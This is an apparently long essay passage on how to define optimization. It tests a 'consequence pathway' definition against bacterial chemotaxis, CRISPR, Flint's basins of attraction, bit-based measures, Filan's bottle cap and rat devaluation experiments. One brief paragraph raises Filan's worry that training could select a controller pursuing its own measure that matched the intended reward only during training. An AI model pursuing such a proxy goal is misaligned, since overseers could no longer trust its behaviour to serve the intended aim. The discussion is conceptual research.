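The action that becomes more frequent is continuing in the current direction instead of tumbling. The cell doesn't set off up the gradient more often than chance, because its direction after a tumble is nearly random, with a slight tendency to continue forward.

Suppose a cell can swim only up or down a gradient, at 20 micrometres per second, and picks each direction half the time. Runs up last 1.2 seconds on average and runs down last 1 second. The cell then spends 54.5% of its swimming time going up, against 50% without a gradient, a rise of 0.13 bits. It drifts up the gradient at an average of 1.8 micrometres per second. In Berg's more realistic simulation, 100 cells drifted up a gradient at an average of 1.7 micrometres per second over ten minutes.

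A uniform liquid is a good baseline because it cuts the pathway simply. The cell still swims, and its receptors and methyl groups still work, but no direction raises the concentration. Finding a baseline for the rat is much harder because the rat gets hungry if the lever stops working.

The methyl groups on the receptors record the result of the cell's recent swimming, but not its direction. The cell is still pointing the way it swam, so its orientation stores the direction. That record is easily lost, because collisions with water molecules can turn the cell by as much as 90 degrees within ten seconds, and a tumble changes its direction at once.

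The tumble doesn't reset the methyl groups, which causes a small credit assignment problem. Suppose the concentration has been rising steadily for four seconds when the cell tumbles and heads straight back down the gradient. With the simplified weights used above, the comparison stays positive for about another 1.5 seconds, so the cell prolongs a run in the wrong direction because the concentration rose during the previous run. A longer memory would smooth out more noise but make this problem worse. Berg thinks that is why the cell averages over only about a second. With a longer average, it might tumble several times before it had a useful comparison.

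The cell also can't detect whether its swimming caused the rise in attractant. In 1974 Brown and Berg put *E. coli* in a liquid where an enzyme produced attractant everywhere at once. Runs became longer in every direction. In *Bacterial Chemotaxis in an Optical Trap*, the experimenters held a marine bacterium in a beam of light and dragged it toward a source of serine. Its motor stopped reversing, but it reversed frequently when they dragged the cell away.

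Each of these bacteria was in much the same position as a yoked rat, whose food arrives whatever it does. The cell's swimming did not affect the concentration, so the definition's first clause fails, but the cell responded anyway. In an ordinary gradient, the same response does depend on the cell's swimming, so the first clause holds.

### Does a single cell optimize?

A single cell in an ordinary gradient arguably counts because it meets all four clauses, if the consequence is taken to be a rise in attractant. When the cell swims in a direction that raises the concentration, its receptors keep a trace of the change, which delays the next tumble. The cell therefore spends more time swimming in that direction than it would in a uniform liquid. If an experimenter reverses the gradient, the cell soon favours the opposite direction.

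The argument against calling this optimization is that the cell never learns a new rule. After an hour of swimming toward serine, it delays its tumbles by the same rule as before. If serine became poisonous, the cell would presumably keep swimming toward it. In 2021, Mattingly and colleagues used an attractant that *E. coli* can't digest, and the cells still climbed the gradient. The rule exists because attractants have often come with food, but natural selection stored that fact over many generations. If we take the consequence to be getting fed, it affects the choice of action through the bacterium's ancestors, much as a thermostat's consequences affect its actions through its designers.

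Another objection is that the cell never considers alternatives. *Deliberation Everywhere*, a forum essay that divides decisions into proposal, promotion and action, classes many movements of single-celled organisms as reactions, like those of a thermostat. But we could also describe each tumble as a proposal and each delayed tumble as a promotion. The cell tries directions one after another instead of comparing them side by side. The proposed definition doesn't require an explicit comparison, so this objection amounts to asking for a stricter definition.

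Under this definition, a single *E. coli* optimizes for rising attractant but not for food. The definition doesn't specify how long a trace must last. A stricter test might require an organism's new strategy to remain after the reward that caused it stops. The rat would pass for a while, and the bacterium would fail within seconds, but that seems to be a test of learning.

Mr Jones, the gardener who waters according to the forecast, also follows a fixed rule. But watering the lawn doesn't change the forecast, whereas swimming changes the concentration the cell measures, so the effect of the cell's action becomes an input to its rule.

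### A bubble in boiling water

A commenter in an online discussion of optimization compared a bubble in boiling water to a bacterium. The bubble wobbles in all directions while gradually rising, and it grows and divides on the way. If the bacterium is an optimizer, why isn't the bubble? Someone replied that the bacterium measures its surroundings and uses the result, while the bubble does not.

The second clause leads to almost the same answer. A bubble rises because the pressure is greater on its underside than on its top. It rises without a record of what happened when it rose a moment ago, and nudging it downward doesn't make it less likely to rise next.

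The bubble's size might count as a record, since water pressure falls as the bubble rises, so the vapour expands, and a bigger bubble usually rises faster. In a pan this effect is tiny, because water 10 centimetres down is at only about 1% higher pressure than water at the surface. Most of the growth comes from hot water evaporating into the bubble, which would happen even if something held the bubble in place. The effect is much larger in the sea, where an air bubble from a diver 30 metres down grows to about four times its original volume by the time it reaches the surface.

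The diver's bubble carries a trace of having risen, and the trace affects its later movement, so the second clause alone can't exclude it. But a bubble kept at its original size would still rise, only more slowly. If the action is moving up, the fourth clause therefore excludes the bubble, because cutting the pathway doesn't change how often it moves up. Bacteria that can't adjust their methylation, by contrast, stop climbing altogether. If the action is rising *fast*, the bubble arguably passes, which is an awkward result.

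Growing and dividing don't make the bubble more like an optimizer either. Bacteria that find food leave more descendants, which inherit the genes for their receptors. When bubbles split, they don't pass on any differences that make some better at rising than others, so natural selection can't act on them.

### A record of a virus

Methyl groups keep a record for seconds, but many bacteria can also keep one for generations. When a virus injects its DNA, a bacterium with a system called CRISPR can copy a short piece, about 30 DNA letters long, into its own genome. RNA copies of the piece then guide proteins to cut any matching DNA. The bacterium's descendants inherit the piece and the resistance it provides. Experiments published in 2007 on *Streptococcus thermophilus*, a bacterium used to make yogurt, showed that adding pieces that matched a virus's DNA made cells resistant to the virus, and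 removing them made the cells vulnerable again.

CRISPR stores information better than chemotaxis does, and what it stores clearly affects what the cell does later. But the first piece of DNA stored from a virus records that the virus was there, not what happened when the cell did something. The cell will cut this virus's DNA more often from now on, although it has never cut it before and has no record of what cutting does. The stored DNA gives the cell a lasting memory and makes its behavior more useful, but it doesn't meet the first requirement for optimization, that an action's consequence be stored.

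Two later steps are more like optimization. First, cells that happen to store a useful piece survive and multiply, so the piece becomes more common in the population. This is ordinary natural selection, except that the virus helped to produce the variation. Second, in some bacteria, cutting a virus's DNA leaves fragments that the cell can store as more pieces, which makes it better at cutting that virus's DNA in future. The cell then stores a consequence of cutting that leads to more cutting, but the stored pieces don't show whether cutting helped the cell.

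### Two views of bacterial agency

Philosophers of biology disagree about whether a swimming bacterium is an agent. Desmond (2023), in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, thinks that moving toward a goal isn't enough to make an organism an agent, because natural selection may have already fixed how it responds to each kind of signal. In his view, agency begins when those inherited responses conflict and the organism has to resolve the conflict itself. He compares the organism to a judge who must weigh the details of a case that the law doesn't decide.

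*E. coli* can face such conflicts because aspartate attracts it through one type of receptor and leucine repels it through another. When signals oppose each other, bacteria sometimes pause. Desmond asks whether selection has also determined how the pause ends, but leaves the question open. He suggests that it matters whether the arrangement of receptors, which influence one another in clusters, is unique to the individual cell.

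That evidence might not be enough. Genetically identical bacteria differ in how they swim, and chance differences in their receptors could make them resolve the same conflict differently without any real weighing. Desmond excludes purely random choices. A cell could also end a pause with no stored trace of what either direction had led to, so it might count as an agent on his view while not optimizing under the proposed definition. In an ordinary gradient with one attractant, it could easily be optimizing without counting as an agent.

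Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, separate agency from goal-directedness. For them, a system is goal-directed if it tends to return to its course after a disturbance and to find that course from many starting points. They think a larger field around the system guides it, such as a food gradient around a bacterium. They count even a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed. A system has agency to the extent that the guidance comes from inside it. They give a bacterium some agency because its internal structures control its parts, and they give a hurricane a little for a similar reason.

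This implies, oddly, that a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than inside one. With no gradient to direct it, its internal structures fully control where it goes, though it eventually starves. Babcock and McShea accept this implication and argue that organisms do best when they give up some agency to their surroundings. They contrast their view with that of Moreno and Mossio, who tie agency to self-maintenance and so would probably not count aimless swimming as agency.

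The proposed definition ranks optimization the opposite way. Without a gradient, no direction leads to a higher concentration, so the cell has no such consequence to store. Mattingly and colleagues' measurements also suggest that a shallow gradient reduces the cell's agency very little. Babcock and McShea say that one thing controls another if changes in the first reliably show up in the second, but a signal of half a bit per minute leaves most of the timing of individual tumbles to chance or to the cell.

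## Systems that reach a target without storing consequences

A ball released almost anywhere on the slopes of a valley ends up at the bottom, although it keeps no record of how earlier rolls turned out. Some researchers consider this a weak kind of optimization. Their definitions depend on where a system ends up and how reliably it gets there, not on why it takes any action more often.

### A wide basin and a small target

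Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps this tendency if something disturbs it on the way. A configuration is an arrangement of the whole system, so for a team building a house it includes the people as well as the bricks. If someone pulls down a wall overnight, the builders rebuild it.

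A program that finds the square root of two also qualifies. It starts from a guess x, calculates the slope of (x² − 2)², moves x a small step downhill and repeats. If someone overwrites x while the program runs, it still arrives at 1.41421356 from a wide range of new values, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer. With the step size in Flint's code, any x between 0 and about 15.8 leads to √2. At exactly 0 the slope is zero and the program stops. Above about 22.4 the steps are so large that x grows without limit.

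For the ball, the basin is the valley and the target is its lowest point. A push only delays the ball's arrival, but turning the ball into a cube would stop it rolling. A satellite doesn't meet the definition because a small push puts it into a slightly different orbit and nothing brings it back. (Flint later contradicts this by giving a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that a system settles into.) Colliding billiard balls don't meet it either, since moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

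A tree in a sealed space with soil and air does much better than the ball. It grows toward its full size from a seed or a sapling, keeps growing after losing leaves or branches, and can sprout a new trunk even if someone cuts it down at the base. Flint doesn't think any part of the tree does the optimizing. Natural selection helps explain why the seed exists, but it doesn't drive this tree's growth, and altering the DNA in a few cells would hardly affect the result.

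Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. Suppose the valley also contains a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the robot can lift the ball over it, so the system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. That system is also easier to retarget. Reversing one sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead, while no microscopic change to the ball would do that.

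The consequence pathway excludes the satellite and the billiard balls. It also excludes the ball in the valley, but the reason depends on which consequence is meant. Rolling left makes the ball lower, and if someone reshapes the ground so that left leads upward, the ball rolls right. So if the consequence is being slightly lower a moment later, the ball passes the intervention test and is excluded only because it doesn't store that consequence. If the consequence is reaching the valley floor, the ball also fails the intervention test, because someone could dig a hollow halfway down that would trap the ball without changing the direction it first rolls.

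The ball's speed might count as a stored consequence. Rolling downhill speeds the ball up, and the extra speed can carry it further in the same direction, much as a bacterium prolongs a run. But removing this store doesn't make the ball less likely to reach the bottom of a smooth valley, since a ball in thick oil, which has almost no momentum, also gets there.

The tree is a mixed case. When a branch grows into the light, the consequence is more sugar, which is stored and leads to more growth in that direction. Branches in deep shade often die. The tendency to sprout a new trunk, however, presumably spread because ancestors that resprouted left more offspring, so the consequences that produced it occurred in earlier generations.

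A critical review published with Flint's essay points out that the clause about disturbance adds nothing, because a system still inside the basin after a push will by definition move to the target. The reviewer's more serious objection is that the definition doesn't require learning, which lets an agent steer many possible worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. Without that requirement, a list of "optimization risks" would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different remedies from those for AI. The requirement is close to the intervention test, since in both cases the system has to cope with a change in what its actions do.

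### Bits of optimization power

An older approach measures optimization power in bits. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks all possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them and defines p as the fraction that are at least as good as the one that happened. Optimization power is then log₂(1/p). Reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes gives p = 2/8, or 2 bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 19.9 bits.

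The score depends on knowing what the system prefers. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of one in 2³⁰, so a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore requires that assuming a mind with certain preferences shorten the total description of what happens. Stating the desired sequence takes 30 bits, the same as listing the flips, so the assumption doesn't shorten the description. It could if the same sequence kept coming up, unless there was a simpler explanation, such as a two-headed coin that always lands heads.

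Stuart Armstrong, who also writes on LessWrong, objected that the measure reflects how fully a system satisfies its preferences rather than how capable it is. Suppose a system writes a brilliant sonnet, which is all it wanted. An otherwise identical system that wanted to write one in the Andromeda galaxy scores lower for the same sonnet, because it prefers more outcomes to this one. Yet the second system might be more dangerous. A reader replied that writing a sonnet in Andromeda is a much smaller target, which is true, but a system scores higher for a smaller target only if it hits it.

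Readers of the 2008 essay had also complained that the formula leaves out the number of attempts. A program that checks a million random answers and keeps the best will typically score about 20 bits, and a program that finds an equally good answer on its first try gets the same score. Another reader pointed out that a high score isn't always evidence of an optimizer. If any optimizer would score at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

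Repeated successes also cause trouble, because the bits from independent outcomes add up. The chess computer Deep Blue would score higher with every game it won. Yudkowsky notes that its programmers may see only the one-time effort of writing it, whereas the program has to search for good moves in every game. The same problem arises with the rat that learns once which lever works and then gets a hundred pellets.

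### Attempts to improve the measure

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore considers measures based on utilities, numbers that represent how strongly an agent prefers each outcome. But the choice of zero and scale for utilities is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a good measure shouldn't depend on it. Measuring every utility from the worst outcome solves this, but then adding a sufficiently terrible outcome to the list can push the score as close to zero as one likes, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. John Wentworth's way of expressing utility in bits still depends on the scale, because doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits.

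The sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), lists six formal requirements. The score should change smoothly, not depend on utility's arbitrary zero point or scale, be zero when average utility is unchanged, and rise whenever average utility rises. The score for a gamble should also be the average of the scores for its outcomes. Any measure that meets all six is average utility, shifted and rescaled, so it adds little information beyond utility. A clever choice of scale might still make such a measure interesting, but the post treats the result as fairly strong evidence against this.

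Scott Garrabrant proposed dropping the requirement about gambles. His measure is the smallest change to the default probabilities, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, that would do at least as well on average. This is zero whenever average utility falls, so the post adds a negative score for those cases, equal in size to the smallest change that would restore the original average.

In an example adapted from the post, three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, and each is equally likely by default.

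| What happens | Average utility | Yudkowsky's measure (bits) | Garrabrant's measure with the post's negative part (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default, one third each | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Always the middle outcome | 3 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Worst or best, half the time each | 2 | 0.79 | −0.02 |

Yudkowsky's measure gives the gamble the highest score, although the gamble does worse on average than leaving things alone. The extended version of Garrabrant's measure ranks the three in the same order as average utility. Neither measure accounts for how the probabilities changed, so a lucky accident and a practised skill get the same score if they have the same effect.

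Both measures also need a default distribution, which raises the same kind of problem as choosing a baseline for the rat. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reader imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first scores much higher, though both are equally easy to press. Getting a taco is also much harder in a desert than in Berkeley, so the default has to depend on the surroundings. The reader thought that finding the right default was almost the whole problem.

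### Breaking the link between a thermostat and its room

In 2022 J Bostock, another LessWrong writer, looked for a measure of optimization that could apply to a single action and wouldn't require imagining the world without the optimizer. Bostock divides the world into two parts, each of which affects what the other does next, and compares the uncertainty about the next state with what it would be if the pairing between the parts were shuffled.

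In Bostock's example, a room can be cold, warm or hot, and its thermostat can be on high, on low or off. High warms the room by one level unless it is already hot, low leaves it unchanged, and off cools it by one level unless it is already cold. The system is equally likely to start cold and on high, warm and on low, or hot and off. In each case the room is warm one step later, but the thermostat's setting still varies, which leaves 1.6 bits of uncertainty. If any room temperature can instead start with any setting, the uncertainty one step later is 2.7 bits. The difference, 1.1 bits, is the optimizing strength. A smarter thermostat that changes its setting just before the room reaches the right temperature scores 2.2 bits.

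The measure doesn't require a world without the thermostat, but it gives a positive score even to a thermostat that no longer corrects anything. Suppose someone reverses the heater, so that high cools the room and off warms it. From the same three starting states, a cold room now stays cold, a warm one stays warm and a hot one stays hot. The next state has 1.6 bits of uncertainty as before, and shuffling again raises this to 2.7, so the reversed thermostat still scores 1.1 bits. Counting only the uncertainty about the room would fix this, since the working thermostat would then score 1.6 bits and the reversed one zero, but someone has to decide that the room is the part that matters.

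Even the corrected score wouldn't show a consequence pathway. If the heater were reversed, the score would fall to zero and stay there, whereas a system with an open pathway would eventually change its settings and recover.

### The bottle cap and the liver

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan criticizes a simple definition, that a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. He thinks a bottle cap is only a rigid object that an optimizer designed. By that definition, though, the cap is optimizing for water in the bottle, because without it the bottle would soon lose its water to evaporation or to someone knocking it over.

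Filan added the example of his liver because one could object that the cap is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as something with a goal. The liver is much harder to describe. Without it he couldn't work, so his bank balance would be far lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him much richer. It still seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

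Flint does not count the bottle cap as an optimizing system, because the set of target configurations, those with the water in the bottle, is no smaller than the basin, and because nothing tends to bring a water molecule back if it gets outside. He rejects the question of whether the liver is the optimizer, which is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The optimizing system is a person trying to earn money together with the economy, and the liver is a necessary part of it.

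This answer works well for the cap but is less satisfying for the liver. Some parts of a system seem to have more to do with its goals than others, as Flint accepts when he separates the robot from the ball.

A commenter suggested instead calling the cap and the liver "downstream from an optimizer". Filan agreed that their origins matter, but thought this test would also make the earth's crust downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no hotels without the crust. The commenter replied that the system must also be causally downstream, meaning that the optimizer helped produce it.

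The consequence pathway makes that causal requirement more specific. Suppose caps with a shallow thread leak. Customers complain, the complaints lead an engineer to change the drawing, and the factory makes more caps with a deep thread. The action is making deep-threaded caps, the consequence is that the water stays in, and the drawing is the store. The optimizing system is the company with its engineer, not the cap on a particular bottle, which would keep leaking whatever anyone learned from it. The earth's crust has no such history, because hotels didn't lead anyone to make more of it.

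The liver's pathway runs through evolution. Ancestors whose livers broke down poisons survived to have more children, so genes for such livers became common. No similar pathway connects the liver to Filan's bank balance. If his employer stopped paying him, his liver would presumably carry on as before, at least until he ran short of food. Looking for such a pathway gives roughly the right answer about what the liver is for, regardless of how complicated the liver is.

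However, a sick person's liver can meet the definition. Suppose someone with liver disease spends their wages on a drug that keeps the liver working. The liver's work lets them earn money, their bank account stores the money, and the money pays for treatment that makes the liver do more of its work. This meets all four clauses. The definition as it stands doesn't attribute a pathway through a person's choices to that person alone, though one could argue that the patient is the optimizer because the loop runs through their decision to buy the drug.

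Filan later found a counterexample in the other direction. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he imagines playing Go well while, unknown to him, the champion Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, yet he is clearly trying to win. The pathway definition still gives the right answer, because he chooses a move based on what he expects it to lead to, and the champion's presence doesn't change that. Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer too, though perhaps only if the opponent is weaker.

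### Predicting the outcome from a target

Yudkowsky's May 2026 revision of LessWrong's entry on *Optimization* describes optimization as a viewpoint on a process. We take this viewpoint when we can easily predict the outcome by supposing that something has forced it toward a target. So a process is an optimizer to the extent that this supposition is the best way to predict the process.

This is why the entry ranks the chess program Stockfish above a rolling ball. An opponent can't predict Stockfish's next move, because its moves make sense mainly in light of the position they lead to many moves later. Assuming that a ball on a rugged mountain aims for the bottom gives bad predictions, because the ball falls into pits instead of steering around them.

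The comparison depends on the landscape. A marble in a smooth kitchen bowl always ends up at the bottom, and anyone can predict this without calculating its path. Assuming that the marble has a target works well for predicting where it ends up, but the shape of the bowl explains the result just as simply. The comparison doesn't depend on which system we understand better. According to the entry, we could in principle know Stockfish in more detail than the ball, because physical noise affects the ball more.

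Filan objected in 2018 to definitions based on what is easiest to predict. Someone with a program's source code and enough computing power can predict its behaviour step by step without supposing a target, which raises the question of whether the program would then stop being an optimizer. Yudkowsky had already accepted part of this point in 2008. He called the criterion epistemic, meaning that it concerns what an observer knows, and said that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of humans as having goals. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reader complained that the measure in bits seems to make a system's results less optimized the more one knows about its workings. Another commenter replied that knowledge only makes the results less surprising. The reader answered that nothing would then be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. The other commenter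 then separated the measure from the definition, saying that optimization is a system's movement up a ranking and that the bits measure how much of it is happening. This defends the measure better than it defends a definition based on ease of prediction.

The UCB algorithm, a test case from the discussion under Filan's post, repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. It records each option's average payoff, adds a bonus for options it has rarely tried, and picks the option with the highest total. One participant said that it still seemed like an optimization algorithm even to someone who understood it completely. Under the pathway definition, it counts as optimization because the stored record of payoffs makes it choose good options more often, whether or not anyone can predict its choices.

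The prediction account has an advantage with systems whose workings nobody knows. MacDermott and colleagues turned a similar idea into a score computed from behaviour and a causal model. But a supposed target can predict behaviour well even when the behaviour comes from a fixed habit, as with the mouse whose twisted neck always takes it toward the more likely side.

### Disturbing the state or changing the rule

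Suppose an engineer finds a sealed box that keeps a tank of water at 20 degrees. To apply Flint's definition, she can pour in hot water, then cold, and see whether the temperature returns to 20. She can do this in an afternoon without opening the box. But she has to know to track temperature, because other quantities, such as the electricity the box uses, might never settle.

To look for a consequence pathway, she has to run the intervention test, for example by swapping the pipes so that the box's heating output cools the tank. If the box doesn't adapt, it may be an ordinary thermostat, or it may have learned once and then lost the ability to learn, like the drugged rat. To tell which, she would need a record of the box's history, which may no longer exist.

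Flint's test is therefore the better starting point, and for some purposes it may be enough. Someone who wants to know whether the water will still be at 20 degrees after a cold night doesn't need to know how the box came to work. The pathway definition is also a poor guide to how strong the optimization is. A rat that presses a lever slightly more often because of the food meets the definition, even if the extra presses hardly change anything.

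Disturbing a system's state tests it only under the existing rules. An ordinary thermostat and a learning controller may recover equally well when someone adds a bucket of water, but only the learning controller can adapt if someone swaps the hot and cold pipes. Like the thermostat, a ball in a valley recovers from a push, but it can't find another route to the valley floor if something new blocks the slope. If "optimizer" is meant to pick out systems that find new ways to a result, how a system reaches its target is a better guide than the range of states from which it can recover.

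Filan wanted a definition that would let someone tell from a program's code, before running it, whether the program optimizes. Neither test provides this. He worried that training might select a controller that chooses actions by a measure of its own that had matched the intended reward only during training. In a later review of his post, he wrote that as far as he knew nobody had developed such a definition. With UCB, a programmer can at least point to the lines that store the payoffs and the line that uses them. A trained controller may store no results. It could instead work out what each action would lead to and pick the one that scored best.

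## Acting on predicted consequences

Suppose a woman runs a lemonade stall. Last week she charged 4 coins a cup and sold 60 cups a day. This week she charged 5 and sold 50. Each cup costs her 2 coins to make, so her daily profit rose from 120 coins to 150. She estimates that each extra coin on the price will lose her ten sales a day. At 6 coins she would sell 40 cups and make a profit of 160, while at 7 her profit would fall back to 150. On Monday she charges 6 for the first time, and she does make 160.

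Like the technician who pressed the lever for the first time after looking at the wiring, she has no record of her own. Her choice therefore counts as optimization only on the general-fact reading of the definition, and only if that reading includes knowledge from other experience (her sales at 4 and 5) and from inference (some arithmetic).

The pathway is less direct than the rat's. Monday's sales came after she set Monday's price, so they can't have caused it. Her earlier sales did, and they are a guide to Monday's because both depend on how much people in the town will pay for lemonade. So the fact at the start of the pathway has to be this general relation between price and sales. If high prices had put people off less, her sales at 4 and 5 would have shown it and she would have charged more than 6. But if people had bought the same amounts at 4 and 5 and refused on principle to pay more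 than 5, she would still have charged 6 on Monday and sold nothing.

In a town where nobody pays more than 5, the definition's first clause fails, because charging 6 doesn't raise her profit. Yet she reasons the same way in both towns. One reply is that a planner also has a small consequence pathway in her head. When she considers a price of 6, she predicts a profit of 160, remembers that prediction while she considers 7, and settles on 6 because of it. If considering a price and charging it count as two stages of one action, this process meets all four clauses, with the predicted profit as the consequence. She is then optimizing for predicted profit in both towns, and for actual profit only in the town where her prediction is right.

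### Making the food unpleasant

Unlike the stall owner, who can explain why she charged 6, a rat can't explain why it presses a lever. A rat that expects food may press just as often as one whose pressing has merely been strengthened. To tell the two apart, psychologists make the food unpleasant to the rat away from the lever, then let the rat press without delivering any food. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) points out that withholding the food makes this a test of what the rat already knows, because the rat can't learn anything new about the lever's rewards.

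Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free, regardless of what they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated within each session. The experimenters then made half of the rats averse to the food they had worked for and the other half averse to the free food. In both experiments, the rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. Later tests with a working lever confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference in pressing came from which food each rat was averse to.

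The two-lever rule from an earlier section can't produce this result. It stores only the probability of pressing, and nothing had happened at the lever to change that probability. The rats must have stored what pressing brought and combined it with what they had since learned about the food. However, they had learned by pressing that pressing brings this food. The experiment therefore shows that part of what guides a rat can come from something other than the results of its pressing, but not that a rat can do without a record of those results, as the stall owner did.

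Both kinds of rat meet the proposed definition. One stores how strongly to press and the other stores what pressing brings, but both press more often because pressing has led to food. According to the lecture notes *Instrumental Action*, Dickinson later defined an instrumental action as one controlled by the contingency between the action and an outcome. This is close to the proposed definition but does not explicitly include a store or a baseline.

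A drop in pressing isn't always a sign of planning, either. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) taught sixteen thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse for half of them. After training with water, the rats had one half-hour session in which the reward was sugar solution. Immediately afterwards, eight of them got an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The other eight got it six hours later, which earlier work had shown to be too late to put them off the sugar.

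During the sugar session, both groups performed the first action about 6 times a minute and the second about 7 times. In a test the next day without any reward, the rats that had fallen ill straight after the sugar performed the second action much less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, all the rats fell ill straight after the sugar, and half of them tasted it again before the test. Tasting it again reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

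Balleine and colleagues conclude that the action closest to the reward depends on a Pavlovian process that doesn't require knowledge of what the action brings. The earlier action depends on how much the rat values the sugar, and this value changes only when the rat tastes the sugar and finds it has become unpleasant. If they are right, a rat that plans still depends heavily on stored consequences. It has stored what the two actions lead to and what drinking the sugar was like, and it combines them without ever having experienced the whole sequence.

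Other rats behave as if they had stored only the strength of a habit. In 1980 Adams trained rats for five days and then gave them an aversion to the pellets they had earned. Nelson reports that these rats pressed the lever as much as the controls when no food came, but pressed less once it delivered pellets again. *Stimulus control of habits* describes the same pattern in rats that had learned which lever to press for each signal. After receiving lithium chloride, they ate far fewer pellets, but when pressing produced no food, they pressed the correct lever about as often as rats that had received a harmless salt solution.

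Long training doesn't always produce habits. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats with at least 100 sessions of training still pressed less for alcohol when they had just had free access to it. The reward schedule seems to matter too. If food arrives after a certain number of presses, pressing twice as fast brings twice as much food, and rats tend to stay sensitive to the food's value. If food becomes available at certain times, pressing faster brings little more, and habits form more readily. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* reports that rats on this second kind of schedule stayed sensitive when food became available about every 90 seconds but not when it did so about every 15. The 15-second group had also received more food in total, which might explain the difference.

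Nelson's experiments suggest that habits form as a rat's rate of pressing becomes steady. Changing the schedule or size of the reward made well-trained rats sensitive to the food's value again. Researchers have struggled to produce habits in people in the laboratory. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes three experiments in which people practised pressing a key for three extra days. When pressing began to make the reward less likely, they cut back as much as people with less practice. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also reports that repetition did not affect how often people kept making responses that were no longer rewarded, although the practised responses felt more automatic.

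The test may partly explain the mixed results. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that experimenters can mistake goal-directed actions for habits if they don't devalue the outcome enough, because someone who still wants the food a little has a reason to keep pressing. Another problem is that a full or unwell rat might do less of everything. Offering two levers helps with this. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats that had eaten their fill of one food pressed the lever for that food less than the lever for another, whether or not they had received cocaine. Neither lever delivered anything during the first five minutes, so the rats were relying on what they already knew.

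### A formula, a guess and a table

The stall owner could have a program do the arithmetic. If she sells a − bp cups at a price of p and each cup costs c to make, the most profitable price is (a/b + c)/2. With a = 100, b = 10 and c = 2, the program returns 6 in one step. It never evaluates 5 or 7, or calculates what a price of 6 would earn, so it seems to store no consequence of charging 6.

The best reply is that the three numbers determine what every price would earn, including 6, and the price the program returns depends on them. The definition doesn't require a separate entry for each action. If customers cared half as much about price, b would be 5 and the program would return 11. If we cut the pathway by giving the program numbers from other, randomly chosen stalls, it would rarely return exactly 6. So the program has a store and passes the intervention test, provided someone keeps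 the numbers up to date.

This reply doesn't work for a single fixed problem in pure mathematics. An experimenter can't move the minimum of (x − 3)² from x = 3, but she can supply a different function whose minimum is elsewhere. A program that finds the minimum by differentiating whatever function it receives will then change its answer, while a program that always prints 3 won't. Both programs are correct about (x − 3)², so whether a one-step solver optimizes depends on what it would do with other problems.

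Whether guess-and-check search counts as optimization depends on whether the action is the draw or the output. Suppose a program draws prices at random from the hundred prices between 0.1 and 10 coins, in steps of 0.1, and keeps the most profitable so far. However long it runs, each draw has a 1% chance of being 6 coins, because the stored profits affect only which price the program outputs.

But the owner charges only the price that the program returns, so returning a price is the action that matters to her. After 100 draws, the program returns a price of 6 with a probability of 63%. If it lost the profit figures and returned one of its draws at random, the probability would be 1%. The stored profit figure for the best price so far accounts for this difference of 6 bits. The program therefore optimizes the owner's price, even though it never learns how to search.

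The store can be even smaller. Another program might draw prices until it finds one that earns at least 155 coins and then stop, without comparing it with earlier draws. It always ends up with one of the 15 prices from 5.3 to 6.7. The only lasting trace of the price's consequences is that the program kept it, since it would have replaced a price that earned less than 155 coins. This arguably meets the definition, which doesn't specify how much a trace must contain.

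In the third case, a system steers toward a distant goal by a fixed rule, with no search and no learning. Chess programs do this when few pieces are left. Programmers have worked backwards from every possible checkmate to compile tables that give the result of every position with up to seven pieces. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves. A program with a table of the best moves plays these wins perfectly without looking ahead, and nothing that happens in a game changes the table. If someone changed how knights move, the program would keep playing the old moves.

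No feedback connects this program's moves to the distant checkmate, but an earlier program worked out where each move led and kept the good ones, so the moves are in the table because of their consequences. Whether the playing program optimizes then depends on whether we count adaptation by its makers, as with the thermostat. But the thermostat's makers had seen heaters warm rooms. If engineers sent the first probe to another star under a fixed program, no earlier arrival could have shaped that program. The engineers would have to rely partly on predictions, which is another reason not to require a record of past successes.

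### A duplicate with no past

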